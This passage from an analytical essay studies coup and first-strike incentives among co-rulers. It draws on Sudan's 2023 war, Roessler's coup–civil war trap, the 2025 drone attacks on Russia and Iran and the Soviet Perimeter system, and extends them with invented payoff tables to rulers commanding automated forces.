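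Burhan chaired the council that governed Sudan alongside civilian politicians, and Hemedti was his deputy. In October 2021 they arrested the prime minister and dismissed the civilian government, but each kept his own force. The fullest inside account of what followed is *Sudan's Transition to War and the Limits of the UN's Good Offices* (2024) by Perthes, the UN's envoy in Khartoum, who admits that his own part in the events may have influenced his analysis. He describes the RSF as legally part of the state's security forces but in practice a semi-private army of Hemedti's family, with relatives and fellow tribesmen in most of its top posts. The family's gold mines gave the RSF its own source of money.

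The two men fell out within months. Protests continued, donors suspended aid, and Hemedti began calling the coup a mistake and courting the politicians he had helped overthrow.

### Why merging the forces was dangerous

In December 2022 both generals signed an agreement to restore civilian rule. The RSF was to join the army eventually, but until then it would answer to a civilian head of state instead of to Burhan. The signatories left the timetable for the merger open, with Hemedti wanting ten years and the army two. RUSI's *'Eating Their Young'* reports that Hemedti also demanded the dismissal of 800 army officers. In late March, Burhan signed a paper that allowed "up to ten years", seemingly without consulting his fellow generals. Some of them were plainly unhappy, and the army's delegates walked out of a conference on the subject before its closing session.

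The timetable mattered because a merger would take away Hemedti's separate command of the RSF, the one thing that made others keep their promises to him. Burhan might sincerely offer him a high rank and a share of power, but once the RSF had dissolved into the army, nothing would stop Burhan or a successor from dismissing him. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described between states, arising here between two members of the same ruling group.

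Some invented figures show why the length of the transition matters. Suppose that each general looks twenty years ahead, that full control of the state is worth 1 a year, that a war would reduce each general's payoff by 0.15 a year, and that Hemedti gets nothing after the merger. If he has an even chance of winning, fighting now is worth 0.35 a year to him, or 7 over the twenty years.

- With a two-year timetable, even full control of the state until the merger would be worth only 2 to him. No offer could match 7, so he would rather fight.
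- With a ten-year timetable, a 70% share until the merger would match it. Burhan could afford this, because he would get 0.3 a year for ten years and then 1 a year for ten more. That is 13 in all, and fighting is worth only 7 to him.

The slow merger therefore makes a bargain possible only if the RSF is no stronger after ten years than at the start. The army expected the RSF to use the decade to extend its influence and entrench its independence. Hemedti thus had a preventive motive to fight if the timetable was short, and Burhan had one if it was long.

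Observers disagree about how much the merger plan had to do with the war. Crisis Group's *A Race against Time to Halt Sudan's Collapse* (2023) calls the security dispute the trigger. In Middle East Eye's *Sudan*, Ehud Yaari, an adviser to the Israeli government, blames the mediators for proposing integration at all. Perthes thinks the two forces would have clashed anyway, because the army would always have wanted to control the RSF and Hemedti's family would always have resisted. He helped run the talks, so he has reason to prefer that view, but the rivalry began well before the agreement. The plan probably affected the timing of the war more than whether it happened, because it set a deadline for a question that the two generals had been able to leave open.

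Perthes and his colleagues proposed that states in the region offer the two generals personal guarantees, which could have helped a promise hold after the merger. Perthes does not think those states were all equally clear that they would reject a military solution.

### Defensive moves in the capital

Both sides brought more forces into Khartoum in early 2023. On 11 March Hemedti agreed to withdraw his forces from greater Khartoum, but his troops were still arriving a month later. The RSF had hundreds of combat vehicles there, and the army moved in heavy tanks, partly to protect its headquarters. Burhan told Perthes that these reinforcements were a deterrent, while Hemedti complained that army tanks surrounded his house. The buildup is a clear example of Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence.

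On 8 April the two men met at a farm outside the city. Reuters' *How Sudan's military factions set path to war as mediation stalled* (2023) reconstructs the meeting from mediators and a diplomat. Burhan asked Hemedti to stop sending troops to Khartoum and to withdraw from El Fasher, a city in Darfur. Hemedti asked for Egyptian forces to leave the Merowe air base, about 330 kilometres north of the capital, because he feared that Egypt, Burhan's ally, would use them against him. They appeared to agree to calm things down and planned to talk the next day, but they never met again.

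Perthes says that UN experts thought Hemedti was wrong about the Egyptians. The RSF surrounded the base anyway a few days before the war, and the army gave it an ultimatum to stand down. Meanwhile, as two military sources told Reuters, the air force spent more than a week studying the positions of RSF camps, and the RSF recruited more gunmen at its bases around the city. The generals had no direct emergency line to each other. On 14 April, Hemedti's brother, the RSF's deputy commander, assured Perthes and his fellow envoys that there would "never be war". Mediators waited for Burhan and Hemedti at the presidential offices at ten the next morning, but neither came.

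### The first hours of 15 April

Witnesses told Reuters that shooting began at about 8.30 at Soba, a camp in the south of Khartoum. Perthes puts the first sounds of fighting at around eight. Sources close to the army told Middle East Eye that at 8.50 about 2,000 RSF fighters attacked Burhan's residence at the army headquarters from three directions and killed 35 of his guards. The fighters had little ground to cover because Hemedti's official residence had direct access to the headquarters and his forces were already in the district.

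By the afternoon, the RSF was claiming to hold the presidential palace, Burhan's residence and the international airport, according to Reuters' *Sudan paramilitaries seize palace, battle with army in capital* (2023). The army denied this and said it had "full control" of the airport and its bases, according to Inquirer's *Fighting rocks Sudan capital as army battles paramilitaries*. Perthes later wrote that the RSF took the palace, the residence and most of the capital within two days, while the army held its headquarters and other strongpoints.

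Each side told him on the day that the other had attacked first. He has since heard three accounts that he considers plausible:

1. Officers loyal to Bashir's old Islamist movement attacked the RSF without Burhan's knowledge, to wreck the return to civilian rule.
2. The RSF attempted a coup and tried to kill Burhan, whom Hemedti would automatically have succeeded as head of state.
3. Both sides had plans to kill the other's leaders. The army struck first, and the RSF then carried out its own plan more successfully.

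The timing somewhat supports the first and third accounts. If the shooting at Soba began at 8.30, the raid on Burhan's house came twenty minutes later. An adviser to Hemedti says gunfire woke the RSF troops at Soba, who then saw army cannons near the camp. But the army's poor performance suggests that it was not ready for war, which fits a coup attempt by the RSF or an attack by a third group. The raid was also so large that it looks planned, whoever fired first. Perthes adds that the fighting could have begun by accident, a possibility he finds missing from the Sudanese debate.

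The war could have begun even if neither general wanted one that morning. If each side had plans to kill the other's leader and their troops were a few streets apart, either side could have taken any shot as the start of the other's plan.

### Why neither side was disarmed

Burhan narrowly escaped but remained under siege in the army headquarters until August, when Ukrainian commandos reportedly got him out. The political scientist Austin Matthews argues in *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?* that Burhan's initial escape was the main obstacle to a quick surrender, because he could still coordinate his army.

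The RSF did much of what a coup plotter is supposed to do, capturing the state broadcaster and the palace, closing bridges and shutting the airport. Chun's men in Seoul had gained from looking like winners, as Singh's argument about coups would predict, but the same signs of victory in Khartoum did not bring the army over to the RSF. The army was an older institution that recruited its leaders mostly from central Sudan, and many of its officers saw the RSF as a threat to their position. They had little reason to join Hemedti even if he seemed to be ahead.

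Neither force was concentrated in one place. The RSF had bases throughout the country, and fighting broke out in several regions on the same day. The army quickly overran RSF positions in the east and in Blue Nile, in the south-east, and held on to its barracks in three of Darfur's cities, while the RSF seized most of the capital. SWP's *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* describes the two as almost equal in military strength, with complementary capabilities. The army had aircraft and heavy artillery, while the RSF was more mobile and better prepared for street fighting. RSF fighters spread into residential areas, apparently to offset the army's advantage in the air. The air force had spent a week mapping RSF camps but could not bomb the RSF into surrender.

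### The war in 2026

The army regained the capital in stages. *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025), by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, dates the army's recapture of the palace to 21 March 2025 and its claim to control the whole city to 26 March. Later that year the RSF set up a rival government in Nyala and, after a long siege, took El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur.

In November 2026 the army was advancing in Kordofan, the region between Khartoum and Darfur. The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold as UN warns of Sudan* (2026) reports that the army had come within about 60 kilometres of Al Nuhud, a major RSF-held city, and that defections among RSF commanders were weakening the force. The RSF and its allies claimed advances in Blue Nile, but IBTimes Australia could not verify them (*RSF-Led Alliance Says It Downed Drone Over Blue Nile*). No truce had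 been confirmed, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026). At least 59,000 people have died, and about 14 million have fled their homes.

Drone strikes have become the main cause of civilian deaths. The UN Human Rights Office verified 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026 and attributed more than 1,630 of them to drones. In allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the office's country chief counts 39 strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities in the first half of the year. Both sides turned to drones partly because they were running short of men, and the army was also running short of aircraft parts. Some of these drones can stay airborne for thirty hours, so neither side has a safe rear area.

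Most drone attacks in the war get through. The National's *Sudan's war becomes drone-driven tech race with civilians caught in the crossfire* (2026) cites ACLED figures showing that, over the previous year, the army intercepted nearly 13% of RSF drone attacks and the RSF intercepted 2.3% of the army's. Yet Adel Abdel Latif, a retired air force brigadier, told the newspaper that drones gave neither side a clear edge. A drone that hits a fuel depot or a market does a lot of damage but does not disarm the other side.

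### Roessler's theory of partners who strike first

Years before this war, the political scientist Philip Roessler had asked why African rulers shut whole ethnic groups out of government when doing so makes rebellion more likely. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, traces the answer to the partners with whom a ruler took power, and Roessler (2016) develops it in the book *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*. The argument has five steps:

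1. Several leaders seize power together, and each keeps some control over soldiers, police or spies.
2. None of them can make a believable promise not to use these men in a coup.
3. Each protects himself by placing people he trusts in important posts, often from his own ethnic group.
4. To his partners, these appointments look like preparations for a coup, so they have a reason to strike first.
5. The ruler removes his partners, and they may then start a rebellion from their home region.

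Roessler calls this the coup–civil war trap. Sharing power with a rival group keeps the peace in the provinces but puts the group close enough to the ruler to stage a coup. Many rulers exclude the rival group, accepting a higher risk of civil war to reduce the risk of a coup, because rebels in a distant province threaten them personally less than a general in the capital does.

He tested the argument on sub-Saharan Africa by combining an existing data set on the ethnic groups represented in each government with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude their former co-conspirators' ethnic groups than other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, the co-conspirators and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime. The book adds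 case studies of Sudan and Congo, based partly on 18 months of fieldwork in Darfur. According to the political scientist Hendrix, the Congolese case concerns the collapse of Laurent Kabila's ruling coalition, which led to the war of 1998–2003.

The factor of sixteen is a relative risk, so a group with a 1% chance of rebelling while it shared power would have a 16% chance afterwards, and a group with a 0.1% chance would have a 1.6% chance. Purges may not cause all of the difference, because rulers are likely to purge partners who were already planning to turn on them, and some of those partners would have rebelled anyway. The finding fits Roessler's theory well, but a ruler with good spies could produce the same pattern without any spiral of fear.

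In a largely favourable review, *Philip Roessler, Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Marks (2019) points out that Roessler treats weak, ethnically divided states as anarchic, with power resting on the threat of force. That describes Burhan and Hemedti well, but it fits less well where courts, parties or a professional officer corps can restrain a leader. Roessler's theory also treats each ethnic group as a single actor, which leaves out quarrels inside it, and some Sudanese accounts of April 2023 centre on a faction within the army.

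The Sudanese war is a useful test of Roessler's theory because it came after his book, and the theory fits only in part. Two coup partners with separate forces did come to fear each other, and Hemedti had filled his command with relatives. But Burhan had not purged Hemedti when the fighting began, and he did not exchange a danger in the palace for a distant rebellion, because the war started at his own house. The Rift Valley Institute also gives more weight than Roessler does to a long struggle between Sudan's wealthy centre and its neglected outer regions, which made the two officer corps rivals whatever their commanders felt.

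Roessler's book concludes that power sharing can result if a ruler's rival is strong and able to threaten the capital, according to a CHOICE review quoted by the publisher. The threat acts as a deterrent, since a ruler who knows that a purge would bring an attack on the capital has reason to tolerate his partner. Burhan and Hemedti were in roughly that position, and they shared power for four years.

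### What a long war does to the incentive to strike

In Sudan, a first strike failed, and both generals survived to fight a war that ruined the country. The prospect of such a war should make a ruler hesitate to strike first, and the earlier example can be adapted to show by how much. Ruling alone is again worth 100, sharing power 99 and dying 0. A successful first strike kills the victim. If a strike fails, or if both rulers strike at once, a long war follows, which each ruler values less than sharing power but more than dying. All the figures are invented.

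| Chance that a first strike succeeds | Critical probability if a long war is worth 30 | Critical probability if a long war is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% | 39% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% |

When strikes usually fail and war is miserable, a ruler needs to be nearly certain that her colleague is about to attack before she strikes first. The prospect of a long war deters her less as strikes become more reliable, because she expects to avoid it, or if she expects to live through it comfortably.

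Whether the prospect of a war lasting years deters a general depends on what he believes. Five days into the fighting, Crisis Group judged that both Burhan and Hemedti thought they could achieve their goals on the battlefield. Diplomats had warned both men of the consequences, and Perthes concedes that he and others underestimated how ready they were to risk an all-out fight. If each thought he was in the bottom row of the table when he was really in the top one, the prospect of a long war would have done little to deter him.

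### Whether automated forces would keep the deterrent

A first strike on an automated force would be decisive if killing one person disabled the whole force. Sudan's army in 2023 had other senior generals and would probably have fought on without Burhan. Perthes thinks it might have removed him itself if he had let the RSF stay independent. The RSF depended more on the family that led it. In the third account of 15 April, the army planned to kill Hemedti and his brother, then use more than 400 of its own officers on loan to the RSF to take over or paralyse its command. An automated force controlled by a single holder of the codes would be even more fragile than the RSF.

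If the machines survive with someone to command them, the evidence from Sudan suggests a long war. Both sides have drones that usually reach their targets, but neither has used them to destroy the other's ability to launch more. Sudan's size also makes it easier to scatter machines, and a junta whose forces were all in one capital would be much less protected. The comparison is loose because people still direct these drones, apparently including foreign operators working with the RSF, and neither general began the war with a mass drone attack. Mohammed Nour, a retired Sudanese general, told The National that it is virtually impossible to win a war without infantry. Armed ground robots might one day remove that limit.

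Even if wars stayed long, automation could weaken the deterrent by reducing the harm they do to the people who start them. Gold and livestock help to pay for Sudan's drones, which spare the armies' own soldiers. A ruler with robots would not have to worry about exhausted troops or grieving families, which would move her from the first column of the table towards the second. If strikes succeeded half the time, her critical probability would fall from 69% to 39%, although the war would be no less terrible for civilians. The war might also be harder to end, since robots would not defect as some RSF commanders did in 2026.

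Merging two automated forces would make Hemedti's problem more acute. Absorbing soldiers takes years, but two rulers could combine their robots in minutes by handing over the codes, and whoever did so first would be defenceless. They could instead each transfer a few machines at a time, so that no single step gave either a large advantage, but they would need a way to check that neither was hiding a reserve or building replacements.

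A ruler who wanted to keep the deterrent could give copies of her codes to several deputies in different cities, so that her forces could keep fighting if she were killed. Her rivals would then have to expect a long war. But each deputy could use the codes against her, so she would again have to worry about her officers' loyalty.

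## Surprise drone attacks in Russia and Iran, June 2025

Neither of Sudan's generals opened the war with a mass drone attack, so Sudan shows little about what such an attack would do to an unprepared rival. The nearest real examples came in June 2025. On 1 June Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases, and on 13 June Israel opened an air campaign against Iran, aided by drones its agents had hidden inside the country. Both were attacks by one state on another, and people controlled most of the weapons. But a ruler who wanted to destroy a colleague's forces in a single morning would also have to get machines close to the target unnoticed and then survive retaliation from any forces they missed.

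### Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers

Russia's long-range bombers fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and can also carry nuclear weapons. Vasyl Malyuk, then head of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told journalists that his agency spent one year, six months and nine days preparing to attack the bombers. In Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), he puts the number of drones at 117. They were small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera.

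The Security Service of Ukraine sent the drones into Russia first and small wooden houses afterwards, according to its *SSU will strike the enemy where they consider themselves unreachable*. Agents hid the drones under the roofs of the houses and loaded the houses onto trucks. They worked from a front company in Chelyabinsk, close to the local headquarters of Russia's security service, UNITED24 Media reports. On the day of the attack, operators opened the roofs remotely and the drones flew out almost simultaneously. The trucks had stopped a few miles from the bases, so the flights probably lasted minutes.

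Malyuk says that the pilots handed over their phones when they arrived at the control room at five that morning, and that each was assigned a specific aircraft to hit. The SBU says that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a planned route. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) could not confirm this claim. Even if it is true, human pilots did most of the flying.

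According to The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025), the trucks headed for five bases, but the one bound for Ukrainka, in Russia's Far East, caught fire and exploded on the way. Drones reached the other four bases, though satellite images showed no obvious damage at Dyagilevo. At Ivanovo, drone pilots hit two radar planes that may already have been out of service, since at least one was missing engines. All the aircraft that outside analysts could confirm as destroyed were at Olenya, in the Arctic, and Belaya, in Siberia.

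### How much of the fleet Ukraine destroyed

Counts of lost aircraft differ widely. Meduza (2025) reports claims by Ukraine and a senior NATO official, and South China Morning Post's *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed* reports the American assessment. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, gives a count based on satellite images and officials' statements.

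| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | about half of them |
| Senior NATO official | about 40 | 10 to 30 |
| American officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Independent analysts | – | 12: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane |

The independent count has held up best. Almost a year later, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, also put the number of destroyed Tu-95s at seven, with one more damaged. In its anniversary statement, *June 1, 2025*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) still claims that 41 aircraft were destroyed.

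The Insider estimates that 12 to 14 bombers, including damaged ones, went out of service at least temporarily. That is up to 15% of the fleet, or about 20% of the bombers that were fit for combat. The 20% figure is uncertain because nobody outside Russia knows how many bombers could fly. Estimates for the Tu-95MS in Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) range from 26 operational aircraft to 58 in total, so the loss of seven could be 12% to 27%.

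Ukraine wanted to reduce the missile raids, not to disarm Russia, so a larger attack might have destroyed a bigger share of the bombers. It would still have missed most of Russia's nuclear force. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, of which only about 200 are at bomber bases. The rest are on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, so Russia would have kept about 89% of these warheads even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber.

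Russia was firing missiles from Tu-95s again by 6 June, according to Ukrainian air force reports cited by UNITED24 Media. The Insider calculates that Russia's air raids grew from an average of about 90 missiles and drones a day in January to 140 a day in August. But Russia moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, which is about 8,000 kilometres from the war and was the one base that the drones had failed to reach. Missions that had taken four or five hours of flying now took about 23, which wears out old engines quickly.

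Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its published doctrine lists an attack on military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response as a possible reason to use them, and some might have expected the loss of nuclear-capable bombers to qualify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such attacks within a local conventional war would not provoke a nuclear response. A ruler whose only way to retaliate is to destroy the capital might also hold back after losing a fifth of her drones, and a colleague considering a first strike might rely on that restraint.

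### Israel's attack on Iran's commanders

Israel targeted people as well as machines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) dates the first air strikes to about 3 a.m. Israeli time on 13 June. By 6.25 a.m. Israel had completed five waves, in which about 200 fighters dropped or fired more than 330 weapons at over 100 targets.

The strikes killed Iran's three most senior officers: Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the general staff; Hossein Salami, who led the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army; and Gholam-Ali Rashid, who ran the main operational headquarters. They also killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the branch of the Guards that controlled most of Iran's long-range missiles, and the heads of that branch's missile, drone and air-defence commands. Israel deliberately spared the political leaders.

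The Israeli military (IDF) said that Hajizadeh and several other senior officials died together in an underground headquarters in Tehran. Melman and Raviv (2025) found in an investigation for ProPublica that Israel had sent a fake message summoning senior commanders to a meeting in a bunker, which Israeli jets then bombed. The bunker may have been the same headquarters. Khrushchev and his allies had also used a meeting to catch Beria, but that meeting was real.

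The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had recruited about 70 commandos from Iran and neighbouring countries. At 3 a.m. they fired drones and missiles at selected air-defence batteries and missile launchers, and a second group attacked the next day. JNS, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Israel had smuggled hundreds of drones carrying explosives into Iran through commercial channels over several years. Iran International quotes a ProPublica source who says the commandos destroyed every battery assigned to them, but nobody has independently confirmed this. The drones helped clear the way for piloted jets, which did most of the damage.

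Iran hit back within hours. *Israel attack hits Iran nuclear sites* (Gambrell and Federman, 2025) reported drone retaliation that morning, and an Israeli spokesman in NTD's *IDF Says 3 Top Iranian Military Commanders Killed in Israeli Airstrikes* (2025) put the number of drones at around 100. Israeli media reported that Israel had intercepted all of them. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) called this immediate response underwhelming and thought damage to Iran's missile launchers was the likely cause. But the Council on Foreign Relations (2025) shows Israel intercepting Iranian missiles over Tel Aviv later the same day, and Iranian missiles killed 29 civilians in Israel during the war.

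Iran also replaced its dead commanders quickly. *Operation Rising Lion explained*, by Zitun, Ben Ari and colleagues, already listed some of the successors on 13 June. Hajizadeh's longtime deputy took over his command the next day, according to Long War Journal's *Israeli airstrikes eliminate senior Iranian military officials* (2025). Israel killed Rashid's successor four days after his appointment.

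### The second attack on Iran, 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. Israel said that the opening strike killed 40 senior commanders, according to Israel National News' *Elimination of Iranian Chief of Staff*. The dead included the officer who had replaced Bagheri as chief of staff. After the first war, Iran had hunted for Israeli agents, and New Lines Magazine judged that the hunt must have caught some innocent people. The new chief of staff's death shows that a surprise attack can succeed against the same leadership twice in less than a year, even after such a hunt.

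Iran could still retaliate. A Washington Post review of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), showed damage to American bases around the Persian Gulf, more than half of it at the headquarters of the Fifth Fleet and three bases in Kuwait. The review is a poor measure of how strong Iran's response was, because it was only a partial count and American forces may have let some missiles through to save interceptors. But it shows that killing many commanders at once did not stop the missile crews from firing.

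### Preparation time and execution time

Ukraine spent 556 days preparing an attack that probably lasted no more than about an hour. Israel's opening waves took less than three and a half hours, and The Jewish Chronicle reports that the Mossad had planned its part for more than a year. The plotters who arrested Beria prepared in at most sixteen weeks, even though they had no drones and had to recruit generals. They were quicker mainly because they already worked in the same building as him.

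These figures support an objection to the idea that machine speed would make juntas more dangerous. Cutting the Ukrainian pilots' attack from one hour to one second would have shortened the whole operation by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Machine speed shortens only the attack itself, and plots usually fail before then because somebody talks or notices.

The SBU came close to discovery at least once. In *Drunk Drivers, Near Exposure, and a Massive Strike*, Litnarovych relates Malyuk's story that an associate accidentally opened one of the roofs in front of a truck driver. The team convinced the driver that the drones were for watching wildlife and catching poachers, and paid him a bonus. The SBU had wanted to attack before 9 May but lost a month when drivers went missing on drinking binges over the spring holidays. It also had to bribe Russian customs officers.

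Malyuk limited the danger by sharing the whole plan with only President Zelensky and one close colleague. The others knew only their own part. The people who built the drones and containers did not know what they were for, and neither did the drivers. Forces News reports that the SBU had also secretly checked the drivers for links to Russia's security services. This division of work reduces the number of people who could reveal the plan (*k* in the Beria example), but it does not protect against a stranger, such as a customs officer, who opens a crate. Hidden machines add this risk to a conspiracy that would otherwise leave little to find except people and their conversations.

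Both operations probably make secret preparation look easier than it is. Much of the public information about them comes from the agencies that carried them out, which have reason to advertise their skill. Also, if police quietly find a truck full of drones before launch, the public never hears about the plot.

The objection applies less to what happens once the attack begins. The generals in Seoul had ten hours to find loyal troops, but a ruler whose colleague's drones arrive within a minute has no time to telephone anyone. A faster attack leaves the victim less time to respond, so it still helps the attacker even if it does nothing for secrecy, which depends largely on preparation time.

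Attackers can also finish preparing long before they attack. Ukraine's containers had batteries and solar panels that could keep the drones charged if the operation was delayed into winter. Israel's agents hid their drones in Iran before the night of the attack. A ruler could prepare an attack on her colleagues during a quiet year, as a precaution, and leave only the last step for later.

Advance preparation matters most for preemptive attacks. A ruler who learns on Monday that her colleague will strike on Friday can't begin an eighteen-month operation. If she has no plan ready, she can only hide, flee or ask for help. If she has one, she may attack within seconds of becoming frightened. Both sides in Sudan may have had such plans. A colleague who discovered the ruler's plan couldn't tell whether she meant it only for emergencies.

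### The same attack inside one capital

Most of Ukraine's work was getting drones across a border and close to bases as far away as Siberia. Members of a junta live in the same city, so one ruler might already have armed drones on a roof across the square from another's office, without having to smuggle them in. Everyone would know about the drones and believe they were there for their owner's protection. Israel had to find out which bedrooms its targets slept in and forge an invitation to a meeting, whereas a member of the junta already knows where her colleagues live and can invite them to a real meeting.

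They also watch each other more closely than Russian customs officers watched the freight. A minister may have spies on a colleague's staff, and he would probably ask why a truck had been parked outside his house since Tuesday. Suppose that the daily risk of discovery is 0.1% for a foreign agency working far from the victim's attention and 2% for a member of the junta. These risks are invented:

| Preparation time | Chance of staying secret at 0.1% a day | Chance of staying secret at 2% a day |
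|---|---|---|
| 556 days | 57% | almost nil |
| 30 days | 97% | 55% |
| 1 day | 99.9% | 98% |

A ruler who needs a month to prepare while her colleagues watch her has about the same chance of going undetected as a foreign agency that needs a year and a half. If her machines are already in place and she only has to change their instructions, close surveillance hardly affects her chances, because her colleagues have so little time to notice. Surveillance is also sometimes weaker than it looks from outside, and the SBU's front company was able to rent offices near the headquarters of the agency responsible for catching it.

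Even if the attack stays secret, it may not destroy enough. Ukraine could accept knocking out about a fifth of Russia's combat-ready bombers, because the surviving bombers could make its war harder but would not kill its president that day. A ruler who attacked a colleague would be within reach of the colleague's remaining drones. Suppose he has 200 and she destroys 95% of them, a far larger share than Ukraine managed. If each of the ten left has an independent 10% chance of getting past her defences, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

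Distance also protected Israel, which is about 1,500 kilometres from Tehran. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than eight hours to get there, which leaves plenty of time to shoot it down. Distance could not protect a ruler from the same drone launched five kilometres away in the same city, because it would arrive in less than two minutes.

A member of the ruling group can make it harder for a colleague to disarm him by keeping his drones in several places. If he uses five sites and her attack on each independently has a 90% chance of success, she destroys all five only 59% of the time. Ukraine did much worse, with confirmed losses at only two of the five Russian bases it targeted.

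It might be easier to stop anyone from giving orders to automated forces than to destroy the forces. Israel killed Iran's three most senior officers in one night, whereas Ukraine put only a minority of Russia's bombers out of action. But Iran could still launch missiles, because deputies took over and crews already knew what to do. So killing a colleague in a ruling group would prevent retaliation by his forces only if he had no deputies with codes and had not ordered his machines to retaliate automatically. In a group of three, the attacker would have to kill both colleagues at nearly the same moment.

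The rulers could try to make an attack on each other require long preparation, which made Ukraine's attack so difficult. For example, they might agree to keep all armed drones at least fifty kilometres from the capital. An attacker would then have to move hers into the city first, and the others might notice in time to leave or object. To enforce the agreement, they would need to search vehicles, including each other's, and somebody would have to command the searchers.

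## Automatic retaliation and the Soviet Perimeter system

A ruler has a strong reason not to kill a colleague if she knows that his machines can strike back after his death. Cold War strategists relied on the same ability, called second-strike capability, to stop nuclear states from attacking each other. The historian Gavin (2026) writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that American strategists came to prize the mutual vulnerability it created. This thinking helped to justify keeping some bombers in the air at all times and, later, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

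Hiding missiles in submarines doesn't protect the people who give the order to fire. Iran could still launch missiles in 2025 because deputies took over from the commanders Israel had killed. Soviet planners feared an attack that would leave nobody to take over, so in the 1970s they designed a system called Perimeter.

### How Perimeter worked

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with the system's designers and operators to explain that the first missile had ordered the launch of the second. In a war, the sequence would have been:

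1. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which lower-ranking officers do not normally have.
2. Equipment at the station monitors its link to the general staff and checks for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and there are explosions, the equipment puts together a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
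4. These rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. The missiles receive it directly and take off without any help from their crews.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Perimeter used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and tried to contact political and military leaders before treating them as dead.

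Accounts differ on how much the system left to human officers. Blair describes a small team at the radio station that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest ran automatically. The journalist David Hoffman told ABC News that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version, called Dead Hand, and rejected it. He imagined a leader thinking, "If I turn on the switch, I give the decision to somebody else". If Hoffman is right, the officers on duty could have refused to launch, even if the Kremlin had been destroyed.

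Hoffman thinks the system was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders. A leader who hears that missiles are approaching has only minutes to decide whether to fire his own before they land, which is called launch on warning. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait. If the attack is real, retaliation will follow even if he dies, and if the radar has picked up a flock of geese, he has not started a war. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, which quotes a Wired article, Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped to build Perimeter, and another source similarly said that it was there to stop overeager Soviet leaders from launching too early. People who built Perimeter have some reason to remember it as a safety device, but the logic holds whatever their motives were.

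Much less is known about Perimeter's present state. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on combat alert and spent heavily on modernising it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* later repeated a Wired report, based on an interview with Yarynich, that the system had entered service in 1985 and was still running. Neither account can establish whether Russia still depends on it in 2026.

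The United States dealt with the same problem by relying on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### A ruler who can retaliate after death

Suppose a member of a junta orders his machines to attack whoever kills him. In the earlier example, ruling alone is worth 100, sharing power 99 and dying 0. A first strike works 90% of the time, a failed strike gets the attacker killed, and if both rulers strike at once each has an even chance of surviving. Now let *q* be the chance that a dead man's machines kill the colleague who survived him. Peace is still worth 99 to her, but fighting is worth less:

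- Striking while he is unready is worth 90 × (1 − *q*).
- Waiting while he strikes is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), because even if she survives and kills him, his machines may then kill her.
- If both strike at once, she can expect 50 × (1 − *q*).

Her critical probability becomes (9 + 90*q*) / (49 + 50*q*). The last column shows the same calculation for a strike that works 98% of the time.

| Chance that his machines avenge him (*q*) | Her critical probability if a strike works 90% of the time | Her critical probability if a strike works 98% of the time |
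|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 68% |
| 90% | 96% | 95% |

Even unreliable retaliation makes a large difference. She already has 99 and can gain only 1 more by killing him, so a 10% chance of dying afterwards far outweighs that gain. Having so much to lose, which made her easy to frighten, also makes her easy to deter.

Her own retaliation system doesn't appear in these figures, because revenge is worth nothing to her once she is dead. She would build one only to deter him. If she has one and he doesn't, he has good reason not to attack her but still has to fear that she will attack him. She might therefore benefit from helping him build his own, just as one of Schelling's partners would buy a padlock for the other.

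People responsible for retaliating might instead make terms with the winner, as officers often do in a coup, but automated systems would not. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

### How automatic retaliation can fail

An automated system might retaliate when nobody has attacked. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the risk over twenty years is 18%. If three rulers each have such a system, and the systems fail independently, the risk that at least one does this within twenty years is 45%.

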